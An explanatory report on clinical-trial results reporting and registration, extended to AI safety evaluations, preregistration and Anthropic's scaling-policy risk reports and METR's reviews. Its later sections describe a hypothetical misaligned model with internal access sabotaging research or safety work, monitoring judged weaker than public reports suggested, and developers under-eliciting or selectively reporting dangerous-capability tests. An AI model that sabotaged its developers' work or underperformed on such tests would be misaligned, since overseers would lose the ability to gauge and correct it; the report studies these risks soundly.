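The FDA usually begins with a pre-notice, a letter asking the sponsor to check its records and reply within 30 days. If the sponsor doesn't fix the problem, the agency can issue a formal notice of noncompliance, and after another 30 days it can seek the daily fine. As of April 2026, the agency had fined nobody. It had sent 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021, according to *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026).

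At its rate of about 17 pre-notices a year, the FDA would need more than 170 years to send one for each of the 3,000 trials in its March messages. The eight formal notices on its *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page went to five companies, two doctors and a foundation. None went to a large drug maker or a university.

The FDA sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). Duchesnay's letter concerned a trial of a drug for nausea in pregnant adolescents. The company had entered results into the registry's system by June 2022 but never completed the submission. The FDA sent a pre-notice almost four years later and the noncompliance letter seven months after that.

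The FDA has explained why it does so little. In 2023 the campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM) petitioned it to send at least 250 pre-notices a year and to impose fines. The FDA (2024) refused to commit to either, saying that no software could reliably identify covered trials, so staff had to read confidential documents for each one. It also said it had to balance this work against other duties that affect public health more directly. A fine would also require evidence and witnesses, and the sponsor could demand a hearing and then appeal twice, the second time to a federal court.

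These burdens are real, and they arise largely because it is unclear what the law covers. But they don't explain why the agency had never fined a sponsor after sending it a formal notice, since by then it had already done the work of deciding that the law applied. The agency said that it prefers voluntary compliance and that all five sponsors that had received notices at that point had resolved their cases.

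The FDA also told the petitioners that more than 430 inspections had found a "high degree of compliance". That is hard to reconcile with its later figure of 29.6% of results missing, unless the sponsors it inspected were more diligent than the rest or fixed their records when inspectors came. The agency said that sponsors quickly addressed most of the problems its inspectors found. It granted one of UAEM's requests, and has published its pre-notices since December 2023.

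### Why sponsors miss the deadline

DeVito and colleagues thought that poor compliance probably reflected a lack of enforcement. Lawyers who advise sponsors tend to blame disorganisation. Wicks and Clissold wrote that most failures they see come from missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion over who is responsible for reporting. Stephanie Agu and Heidi Gertner of the law firm Hogan Lovells told Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*, that researchers focus on journal articles and may forget their separate duty to report to the registry. Lawyers have a reason to describe their clients as forgetful rather than dishonest, so it helps to check their account against the record of who reports.

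DeVito and Goldacre sorted trials by how many the sponsor had registered, and measured several duties under the same law.

| Trials registered by the sponsor | Results on time | Requests for delay on time | Registration on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 11 | 19.4% | 51.4% | 86.1% |
| 12 to 220 | 29.7% | 61.0% | 85.8% |
| 221 to 987 | 47.2% | 80.1% | 88.5% |
| 988 to 3,341 | 66.5% | 87.0% | 93.1% |

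Weak penalties alone cannot explain the differences in the first column. All these sponsors faced the same fines and the same tiny chance of paying one, but the largest reported on time more than three times as often as the smallest. A sponsor with a thousand trials can employ people just to file results, while a doctor running one trial may fill out the registry's forms once in a career.

Another possible reading of that column is that large companies report because they have more to lose. They apply to the FDA repeatedly and must certify in each marketing application that they have complied with the registry rules. Small companies may also have a stronger reason to hide failed trials. McDermott notes that small biotechnology firms often rely on good trial data to attract a buyer, and that buyers who could see a firm's past failures might bid less. For a company with a single drug, posting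 a failed trial could end its chance of a sale.

The smallest sponsors filed almost half of their requests for delay late, which looks like disorganisation rather than secrecy, at least among sponsors that asked for a delay. A company that wanted to keep its results secret would have a strong reason to file its request on time, because a timely certificate makes the secrecy legal.

Sponsors face the same fines for failing to register a trial as for failing to report its results, but even the smallest sponsors registered 86% of their trials on time. Registering is much less work than reporting results. Researchers also have their own reason to register, because leading medical journals refuse to publish trials that were not registered in advance, but no journal similarly requires them to post results afterwards.

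The gap between companies and universities also exists in France, where 69% of private-sector trials completed in 2021 had results in a registry within three years, compared with 21% of public-sector trials, according to Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026). European law also provides for fines.

Lack of staff and routine therefore seems to best explain which sponsors are late, and weak enforcement probably explains why so many of them never built a routine. A university decides how many people to hire for this work, and it can leave the job to individual researchers for years without penalty. Sponsors seem to do better when the FDA has asked for a particular study. RAPS's *Study*, a July 2026 news report, describes research on studies that the FDA requires, or that companies agree to run, when it approves a drug. Companies had published the vast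 majority of the results, though the researchers also counted results published outside the registry.

Deliberate concealment is harder to test because compliance studies track whether results were reported and cannot show whether the missing ones were unfavourable. Marty Makary, the FDA's commissioner when it sent the messages, said that companies were suppressing unfavourable results "far too often". Companies have a better reporting record than universities, which suggests that concealment is not the main cause of the overall shortfall. But a company could withhold one trial in ten because it went badly and still have a high compliance rate. TranspariMED notes that drug companies have hidden evidence of harm in several past scandals. It thinks deliberate concealment is less of a problem in universities, where reporting a failed treatment does little for a researcher's career.

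### Public trackers and reminders

The Oxford tracker has tried to supply some of the missing pressure on sponsors to report results. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* introduces it: "The FDA are not publicly tracking compliance. So we are, here." The tracker names the sponsor of every overdue trial, gives the number of days overdue, ranks sponsors and totals the fines the government could have imposed. It was still being updated weekly in November 2026.

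Publicity of this kind had little visible effect at first. DeVito and colleagues, who built the tracker, found no improvement in compliance between July 2018 and September 2019, and the share of trials reported on time was slightly lower by January 2021. A similar tracker for European trials had more effect. According to *Improving research transparency with individualized report cards*, campaigners used it to persuade policymakers to demand change from universities and other research institutions, which then improved quickly. The tracker seems to have worked there because people with influence over the institutions acted on it.

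Direct reminders have better evidence behind them. The same study describes a randomised trial in which Maruani and colleagues emailed the investigators of some completed trials in 2014 about their duty to post results. Six months later, 24% of those trials had results, compared with 14% of the trials whose investigators were not emailed. When a German registry reminded investigators to finish draft registrations, 11% did so within five weeks, compared with 4% of those who received no reminder. Formal letters seem to work too. UAEM, which is critical of the FDA's record, says that the notices the FDA did send were highly successful.

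If the FDA's March 2026 messages had the same effect as Maruani's emails, an increase of ten percentage points across 3,000 trials, they would produce about 300 more sets of results. Till Bruckner, TranspariMED's founder, also expects hundreds more. But Christopher Morten, a law professor behind the UAEM petition, worried that the effort might be "more symbolic than substantive", and Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania called for fines.

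By early November, no one had published a count of the results that followed. TranspariMED plans to obtain the list of recipients through a freedom-of-information request, check which trials have since reported results, and name the sponsors that have not acted. It will still be hard to tell how much the messages achieved, because the FDA did not set aside a comparison group. In Maruani's trial, one in seven of the studies whose investigators received no reminder still had results within six months.

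## Registering a clinical trial before it starts

A deadline for results achieves little if nobody outside the company knows that the trial took place, so US sponsors register a trial around the time it enrols its first patient. They publish an entry stating what the trial will test, on how many people, and which outcome will count as the main one. Readers can later use this entry to tell whether the results were never published or the researchers switched the main outcome.

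### The editors' rule of 2005

ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, but sponsors were slow to use it until medical journals made registration a condition of publication. In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose members included *The Lancet* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*, announced the policy in a joint editorial, *Clinical Trial Registration*. The eleven member journals would consider a trial that began enrolling after 1 July 2005 only if its researchers had registered it by the time they enrolled the first patient. Trials already under way had until 13 September that year to register.

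Enrolment is a good milestone trigger because it comes before anyone knows the results, so a sponsor cannot wait to see whether a trial succeeds before deciding whether to disclose it.

The editors expected companies to object that registration would reveal their research plans to competitors. They argued that greater public confidence would make up for this disadvantage, but offered no evidence. The 2007 law that set the deadline for reporting results also required many trials to be registered.

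Some companies registered their trials but disclosed very little. De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues (2005), in *Update on Trials Registration*, complained that certain drug companies had entered "investigational drug" where the drug's name belonged. The editors adopted a list of 20 required items from the World Health Organization, including the primary outcome and when it would be measured.

### Why researchers have to choose the outcome first

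Suppose a drug does nothing, and researchers measure ten independent outcomes. They test each at the usual 5% level, which means that chance alone has a 5% probability of producing a "significant" difference. The probability of at least one false positive is:

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

A team that can choose its main outcome after the trial therefore has a 40% chance of finding a false positive to report. In a two-sided test, half of these false positives would make the drug look harmful. The chance of finding at least one false benefit is 1 − 0.975^10, or about 22%, compared with 2.5% for a single outcome named in advance.

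Real outcomes are rarely independent, because a patient who improves on one measure often improves on others, and this lowers the figure. But researchers can also choose among time points, groups of patients and methods of analysis, which raises it. They could correct for the number of outcomes by testing each of the ten at the 0.5% significance level, which brings the overall chance of a false positive back to about 5%. Readers need to know how many outcomes there were to check whether a correction was needed.

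### Antidepressant trials in FDA files and in journals

To measure how many trials are missing from journals, researchers need a complete list from another source. The FDA has one for drugs that companies want to sell, because companies must register with the agency every trial they intend to use in a marketing application, specify their methods in advance and later submit the raw data. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, used these files to find 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients. They then searched for matching journal articles and asked the companies about any they could not find.

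| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Published in line with the FDA | Published as positive, against the FDA | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read all the published articles would have seen 51 trials, 48 of them (94%) apparently positive. By the FDA's analysis, 51% of the full set were positive. The drugs did beat placebo, but by less than the articles indicated. The average benefit over placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the articles and 0.31 in the FDA's data.

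Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing papers or journals had rejected them. Rejection is a less likely explanation for the 11 trials that were published as positive. In each, the planned primary outcome had shown no significant benefit. Nine of the articles omitted that outcome, and two gave it less prominence than a more favorable result.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. All 15 positive trials were reported accurately, as were 7 of the 15 negative ones (47%, up from 11% for the older drugs). The exaggeration of the benefit fell from 0.10 to 0.05 standard deviations.

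Their list of trials gives some evidence that registration helped. All 22 trials with a public registry number were published in a journal in some form, but six of the eight without one were not. The sample is small, and five of the six unpublished trials were of a single drug, vilazodone. Registration did less to ensure honest reporting. Two registered trials of another drug, desvenlafaxine, each failed and were published only in a combined article that used a different method of handling patients who had dropped out. With that method, the pooled result became significant.

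Turner and colleagues think the new policies probably played a major role in the improvement. They note that registrations rose by 73% in five months after the editors' announcement. But antidepressants had also attracted lawsuits and critical research, which might have changed companies' behaviour anyway.

### Large heart trials before and after registration

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined whether registration affected trial results. They looked at 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only two of the 25 published from 2000 onwards (8%).

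Twelve of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on another cardiovascular measure. If their researchers had been free to present that measure as the main result, up to 14 of the 25 (56%) might have looked successful, nearly the same rate as in the earlier trials. Seven of the 30 earlier articles did not identify a primary outcome, while all the later ones did.

This fits the idea that registration stopped researchers from choosing their best result, but does not prove it. Every later trial was in the registry before publication and no earlier trial was, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the drop. Kaplan and Irvin found that tougher comparisons were not the reason, since about 60% of trials in both periods used a placebo. It is harder to rule out that the later treatments were less promising. Of the 25 later trials, 18 had received funding before the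 registry opened in 2000, so many probably registered partway through. For those trials, the researchers' own protocols may have mattered more than the public entry.

### Outcomes switched in leading journals

Registration reveals a switched outcome only if someone compares the registry entry with the published article. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared each article with the protocol written before the trial started or, if that was unavailable, with the registry entry.

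They found undeclared discrepancies in 58 trials (87%). That figure includes articles that dropped only a minor outcome, so it overstates how many were seriously misleading. But 13 trials (19%) failed to report at least one planned primary outcome. The articles also contained 365 new outcomes that the researchers did not identify as new, an average of more than five per trial.

Researchers can have good reasons to change an outcome, for example if a measurement proves unreliable. The reporting guideline that Goldacre and colleagues applied allows changes as long as the article declares and explains them. Goldacre and colleagues added two outcomes to their own study and reported the additions.

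The researchers sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. *The New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. The *New England Journal* said that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, which had taken the researchers between one and seven hours per trial. *JAMA* said that inaccurate registry entries were more a matter for the people who run the registries. Both also said they lacked space to report every planned outcome, although their articles reported dozens of unplanned ones.

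One dispute shows why a trial's registry entry should specify when outcomes will be measured. *The New England Journal of Medicine* insisted that an article on a virus treatment had reported a planned outcome, and pointed to a result from the fourth week of treatment. But the planned outcome was the result four weeks after treatment ended.

The editors of *Annals of Internal Medicine* complained, with some reason, that registry entries were often vague or out of date. For one trial in that journal, Goldacre and colleagues found three different sets of planned outcomes, in two registries and a protocol from the same period, which would allow a sponsor to choose later whichever set suited the results.

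### Late registration

A researcher who registers late may already have seen some of the data. ICMJE's current policy, *Clinical Trials*, states that registering a trial when submitting the paper meets none of the purposes of registration, but it lets editors make rare exceptions. Other publishers are more lenient. BPG's *Clinical Trial Registration* (2016), last updated in March 2026, gives researchers six months after they enrol the first patient. In the UK, rules in force since April 2026 require registration before recruitment starts or within 90 days of approval, whichever comes first, according to Citeline, a provider of clinical trial data.

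A stronger remedy is the Registered Report, in which a journal reviews the plan and provisionally accepts the article before the study begins. Authors and editors then cannot choose what to publish based on the results. More than 300 journals offered this format by late 2021, but Turner and colleagues noted that the major medical journals had been slow to adopt it.

### Registering an AI safety test in advance

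A developer testing an AI model has at least as much freedom as a drug company. It chooses the test, the version of the model, the prompts, the number of attempts and the scoring rule, and it can often repeat the whole test cheaply. Larkfield, the invented company, has a cyber threshold of three complete attacks in ten attempts. With good tools, its model has a 79% chance of crossing that threshold. If Larkfield runs the test five times and reports only the lowest score, the chance that this score is below the threshold is 1 − 0.79^5, or about 69%.

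Developers have made similar choices with public rankings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, let a few companies test several versions privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models' results on tests that developers publicize with their results on other tests, and found no statistically significant evidence that developers were reporting scores strategically or optimizing for particular tests. Both studies concern tests on which developers want high scores, so they reveal little about tests for dangerous abilities.

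The most detailed proposal for advance registration comes from Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*. Before collecting data, evaluators would file the test's purpose, methods and planned analysis in a time-stamped repository. Afterwards they would file a report explaining every departure from the plan. Carro and colleagues point out that leading developers disclose very little in their model reports about why they chose their tests or whether they ran others and left them out.

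In red-teaming, testers attack a model to find harmful behaviour. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proposes that developers register four things before deciding on release: the kinds of harm they will look for, how rare a failure the test should be able to detect, how they will sample, and what result would change their decision. Rarer failures require longer tests. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 1,000 attempts, testers need about 3,000 attempts.

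A drug normally stays the same throughout a trial, but a developer may retrain its model many times during testing. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) dealt with this by fixing the exact version of each model, along with the prompts, pass criteria and scoring scripts, before producing any results. The software stopped if a provider returned a different version.

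*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) went further and registered a test for models that did not yet exist. The researchers tried out their method on 14 available models, registered the plan on 25 March 2026 and then applied it to six models released later, so they could not have adjusted the plan to suit those models. This works well for outside evaluators, but a developer can try out tests on every intermediate version of its own model. Carro and colleagues suggest specifying in advance which tests will track progress during development and which will judge the final model. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) also proposes that researchers disclose how many prompts and models they tried before settling on a plan.

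Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, calls advance registration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation and reports a study that used it. The study tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both alone and inside three kinds of software that organise a model's work, and scored 60,112 responses. After registering the plan, Gringras realised that questions meant to measure sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, tested factual recall instead. Gringras put the correction on the public record by registering an addendum, which added a proper sycophancy test and kept the original questions as a comparison.

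The same study shows how much a scoring rule can matter. If Gringras had identified refusals by keywords instead of using an AI model as the judge, that choice alone would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

A drug company also usually wants its trial to show an effect, while a developer testing for dangerous abilities usually wants to find none. The developer could register a weak test and follow the plan perfectly. According to the UK's AI Security Institute, research suggests that better ways of drawing out a model's abilities can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation. A plan that fixed the prompts and tools too early could therefore lead testers to underestimate the model. It would be better to register a minimum level of effort, let testers go beyond it and require them to report every run. Carro and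 colleagues say that the institute already uses advance registration in its own evaluations.

Public registration also has drawbacks. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, a forum post, argues that researchers should not have to publish dangerous results, and warns that silence after registration could itself reveal information. A public plan could also show competitors which abilities a developer expects its next model to have, a concern similar to the one the medical editors' critics raised about drugs. Carro and colleagues would allow private registration with a trusted outside body. This would protect the details, but the public could no longer spot a missing test unless that body at least published how many tests developers had registered and how many they had reported.

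Carro and colleagues concede that their protocol is a poor fit for evaluations on very short timelines, which are likely when a company is rushing to release a model before its rivals. They also leave open who would run the registry. Medical editors could enforce registration because researchers needed to publish in their journals, but a developer can release a model without any journal's approval.

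## How AI companies' safety frameworks trigger reports

An AI company chooses the capability thresholds in its safety framework, tests its own models, decides whether one has crossed a threshold and writes the report. It can also change the rules, and Anthropic, whose framework is the oldest, revised it eight times between September 2023 and July 2026. Clinical trial reporting has outside constraints that these frameworks lack. The deadline runs from a date, and medical editors with no stake in the drug enforced registration.

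That framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, became a template for others. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have since adopted something similar. Governments encouraged such frameworks, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish their own, with thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds, but there were no penalties for breaking these promises.

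### Levels and thresholds, 2023 to 2025

The first version of Anthropic's policy defined AI Safety Levels, which matched degrees of dangerous ability with the safeguards each required. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place in time.

It also required Anthropic to reassess its models every three months, and whenever "effective compute" had grown fourfold. Effective compute is the computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in training methods. A model that passed the tests was supposed to remain safe until its effective compute had grown sixfold. Since the next test came after a fourfold increase at most, the model would be retested before it reached that limit.

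A year later Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and found several shortfalls. It had finished its latest tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as giving the model many attempts and keeping the best. In one area of risk, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because nobody knew how to predict one with confidence. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models meaningfully less safe. The delay hardly matters, but the weak elicitation does, because it makes a model look further from a threshold than it is. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing that problem, which outsiders would have had trouble discovering on their own.

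Version 2, in October 2024, lengthened the testing interval to six months. Anthropic said the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test often instead of testing well. Version 2 also stopped tying each threshold to tests chosen in advance. Staff would instead write a report arguing, from whatever evidence seemed best, that a model was still far enough from the threshold. This change was reasonable because a fixed test can miss a new danger or go out of date within months. But outsiders can check a score against a cut-off far more easily than they can check an argument about how close a model is to a threshold.

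In March 2025 Anthropic split its threshold for AI research into two. A model would cross the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic would then have to write an "affirmative case", a document identifying the most pressing risks from misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) and explaining how the company had dealt with them.

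By 10 February 2026 Anthropic was struggling to apply this threshold. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Anthropic had already prepared for this by publishing a practice report on misalignment in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), published with a review by METR, found the risk very low but not negligible. When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5, it promised a similar report for every later model that was clearly more capable. It is much easier to tell whether a new model is more capable than an old one than whether it can replace a junior researcher.

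For the Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) read a version that included five passages missing from the public one.

### What changed in February 2026

Two weeks after its note on Opus 4.6, Anthropic published version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a complete rewrite. It replaced the AI R&D-4 threshold, and the promise of an affirmative case attached to it, with a single, higher threshold for automated research.

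The most disputed change in Version 3 was that it dropped the commitment to pause. Earlier versions implied that Anthropic would stop if it could not keep risks acceptable, although Williams and Freund point out that a footnote had always contained an escape clause. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, but Version 3 turned stronger protection of its model files against theft by governments into a recommendation for the whole industry.

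Part of the reasoning was that, under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could oblige Anthropic to adopt very expensive safeguards or to pause. This gave the company an incentive not to declare a crossing, which could mislead the public about the risk. Larkfield, the invented company with a cyber threshold, has the same incentive to stop its test at two successes. Making the consequences of a crossing less burdensome is one way to encourage companies to be honest about whether one has happened.

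Anthropic replaced the old commitments with risk reports and a public list of safety goals, which it calls ambitious but not binding. In each report, it must explain whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risk and discuss whether the models have crossed any thresholds. It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if other companies' models pose just as much.

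### The reporting rules, step by step

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, combines a calendar with three milestone triggers.

| What happens | What Anthropic owes | When | Who decides that it has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time passes since the last risk report | A new risk report | Every three to six months | Nobody has to, though Anthropic picks the day |
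| It releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed | An analysis of that model's risks | At release | Anthropic judges what is "significantly" more capable |
| An internal model could pose risks significantly greater than those of any model it has publicly analysed | An analysis of that model's risks | Within 30 days of Anthropic's finding | Anthropic |
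| A risk report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted" | An external review | Anthropic asks for comments within 30 days | Anthropic on capability; its leaders, board or trust on redactions |

The timing rules are the firmest part of Anthropic's framework. A risk report describes the company's models as of a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication. The August 2026 report had a coverage date of 15 July and appeared on 14 August, the full 30 days later, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). The report did not cover Claude Opus 5, which came out after the coverage date.

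Anthropic's risk reports cover every publicly released model. They cover an internal model only if Anthropic has determined that it could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or from automating research, than those in an earlier report. Any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research automatically meets this condition. The August report covered an unreleased model, which Anthropic calls Model 2.

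The release trigger has a sensible safeguard against a series of small improvements. Anthropic has to compare each new model with the last one it analysed, not the last one it released. Suppose it publishes a full analysis of one model and then releases three successors without any, each 10% better than the one before on some measure. The third is about 33% better than the analysed model (1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1). At some point the company has to call the total improvement significant, although the policy gives no number.

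For internal models, the 30 days run from Anthropic's finding, not from the day staff start using the model. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. If this rule had applied and Anthropic had reached its finding on the first day of that use, the public would have received an analysis at least 12 days before the announcement. If the finding had taken a month, the analysis could have come due well after the announcement.

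Anthropic also decides what to remove from the public version. The policy lists four reasons for redaction (legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy) but does not limit the company to them. Since July, the company has had to disclose that each redaction exists, and it aims to give a brief reason. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve the report. At least 200 employees must receive the full text and can object if they think the public version is misleading. Until July, the policy promised the full text to all staff with regular clearance.

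External review is required only if two conditions are both met. First, Anthropic has concluded that a model in the report crosses the threshold for automated AI research, which makes it "highly capable". Second, the public version of the report is so heavily redacted that readers could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. Any of four parties can declare that the redactions are that serious: the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board, or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to hold the company to its public mission.

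Requiring both conditions makes some sense, since outsiders can check an unredacted report for themselves. But if a model falls just short of the threshold, Anthropic can redact the report as heavily as it likes without triggering a required review. Since April, the trust has been able to demand a review even when those conditions aren't met, but Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report.

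When a review is compulsory, the trust approves the choice of reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff. They receive the report with nothing removed except for legal reasons, and they must say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. Anthropic cannot restrict what they publish, except for confidential information.

Nobody can fine Anthropic for breaking its own policy. It has promised to hire an outside party about once a year to check whether it followed the main procedures, but not whether its conclusions about risk were right.

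### Measuring whether AI is speeding up AI research

The threshold for automated research now determines whether a review is compulsory, so the test for crossing it matters. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. The original wording could mean either twice the progress or twice the productivity of each researcher. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant progress. In July, it rewrote the definition again, a week before the coverage date of the August report.

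Under the July wording, a model can cross the threshold in two ways. It can be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Or AI progress can speed up dramatically, which requires all of the following:

- Progress is at least twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without major help from AI, and twice as fast as the best sustained rate it saw before AI helped much.
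- It is plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the increase, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- If the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate further.

Twice the rate of progress is a higher bar than it sounds. In Anthropic's own illustration, a normal year brings three times as much computation and training methods that are three times as efficient, so effective compute grows by 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years in one would bring growth of 9 × 9 = 81. The relative rate of progress is therefore:

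rate = ln(growth in effective compute) / ln(9)

Now suppose that AI speeds up only the work on training methods, while computation still triples.

| Growth in computation | Gain from better methods | Growth in effective compute | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3× | 9× | 1.0 |
| 3× | 9× | 27× | 1.5 |
| 3× | 27× | 81× | 2.0 |

If AI doubled the speed at which researchers improve their methods, overall progress would be only 50% faster. AI would have to triple the speed of those improvements to reach the threshold.

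The July revision also settled the harder case in which easy ideas have run out, progress would have fallen to half its old rate, and AI tools bring it back up to normal. AI has then doubled the rate of progress, but nobody looking at the results would see any acceleration. Anthropic decided that this does not count, because the threshold is meant to detect the start of a runaway process and a steady trend may continue. That decision is defensible, but it means that a company could come to depend on AI for half its progress without crossing the threshold.

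Ordinary capability tests no longer help much. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model probably couldn't automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model made poor choices about what to measure and prioritise. ai.rud.is notes that by August, models were also doing so well on Anthropic's best task-based tests that the scores were no longer informative.

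In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR replied in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR considered the survey evidence weak and thought research could accelerate a great deal before AI automated all of it. In May, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines the two had discussed.

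In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

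METR made its own estimate from an index that combines many benchmarks. It found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, but said it was very unsure.

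An estimate of 1.9 with that much uncertainty cannot show whether progress had at least doubled. If the interval is read loosely as a spread of probabilities, the chance that it had is around 40%. A company that declares a crossing only when its best estimate passes two would not declare one here, but a company that declares a crossing whenever it can't rule one out would. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) takes something like the second approach. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's "early warning threshold".

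METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that few readers can judge the evidence for themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators had found most informative. The redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The evaluators add that other experts might have interpreted much of this evidence differently.

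### METR's review of the misalignment section

Anthropic's other main worry is that a misaligned model with broad access inside an AI company could sabotage research or safety work and make a later catastrophe more likely. Between February and August, it raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that serious, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably stop most of the remaining harm.

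In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published by METR on 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument and agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low in July. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic damage. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, the next large jump in ability could make the low rating wrong without Anthropic noticing.

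The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After reading them, the reviewers thought that Anthropic's monitoring of its models, one of the main safeguards, was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public report had no way to find this out. The external-review rule is meant to address this kind of redaction, but it applies only once Anthropic concludes that a model is highly capable.

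Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from the internal report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, which is more control than its policy would allow over a compulsory review. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed no conclusions after hearing the company's comments. That speaks well of Anthropic's conduct in this case, but reviewers who know that a company can block publication may write more cautiously from the start.

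### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and said Anthropic would do so regardless of what the others did. On 15 October the company announced that six METR staff had begun receiving nearly the same access as its own risk team, along with company computers and desks. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, adds that Anthropic cannot veto the risk analysis the METR staff publish.

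METR's study of research acceleration shows the benefits of closer access. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed around fifteen employees and examined internal data on computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Anthropic could still redact confidential material, but METR could tell the public that it had done so and whether the missing material mattered to the conclusions.

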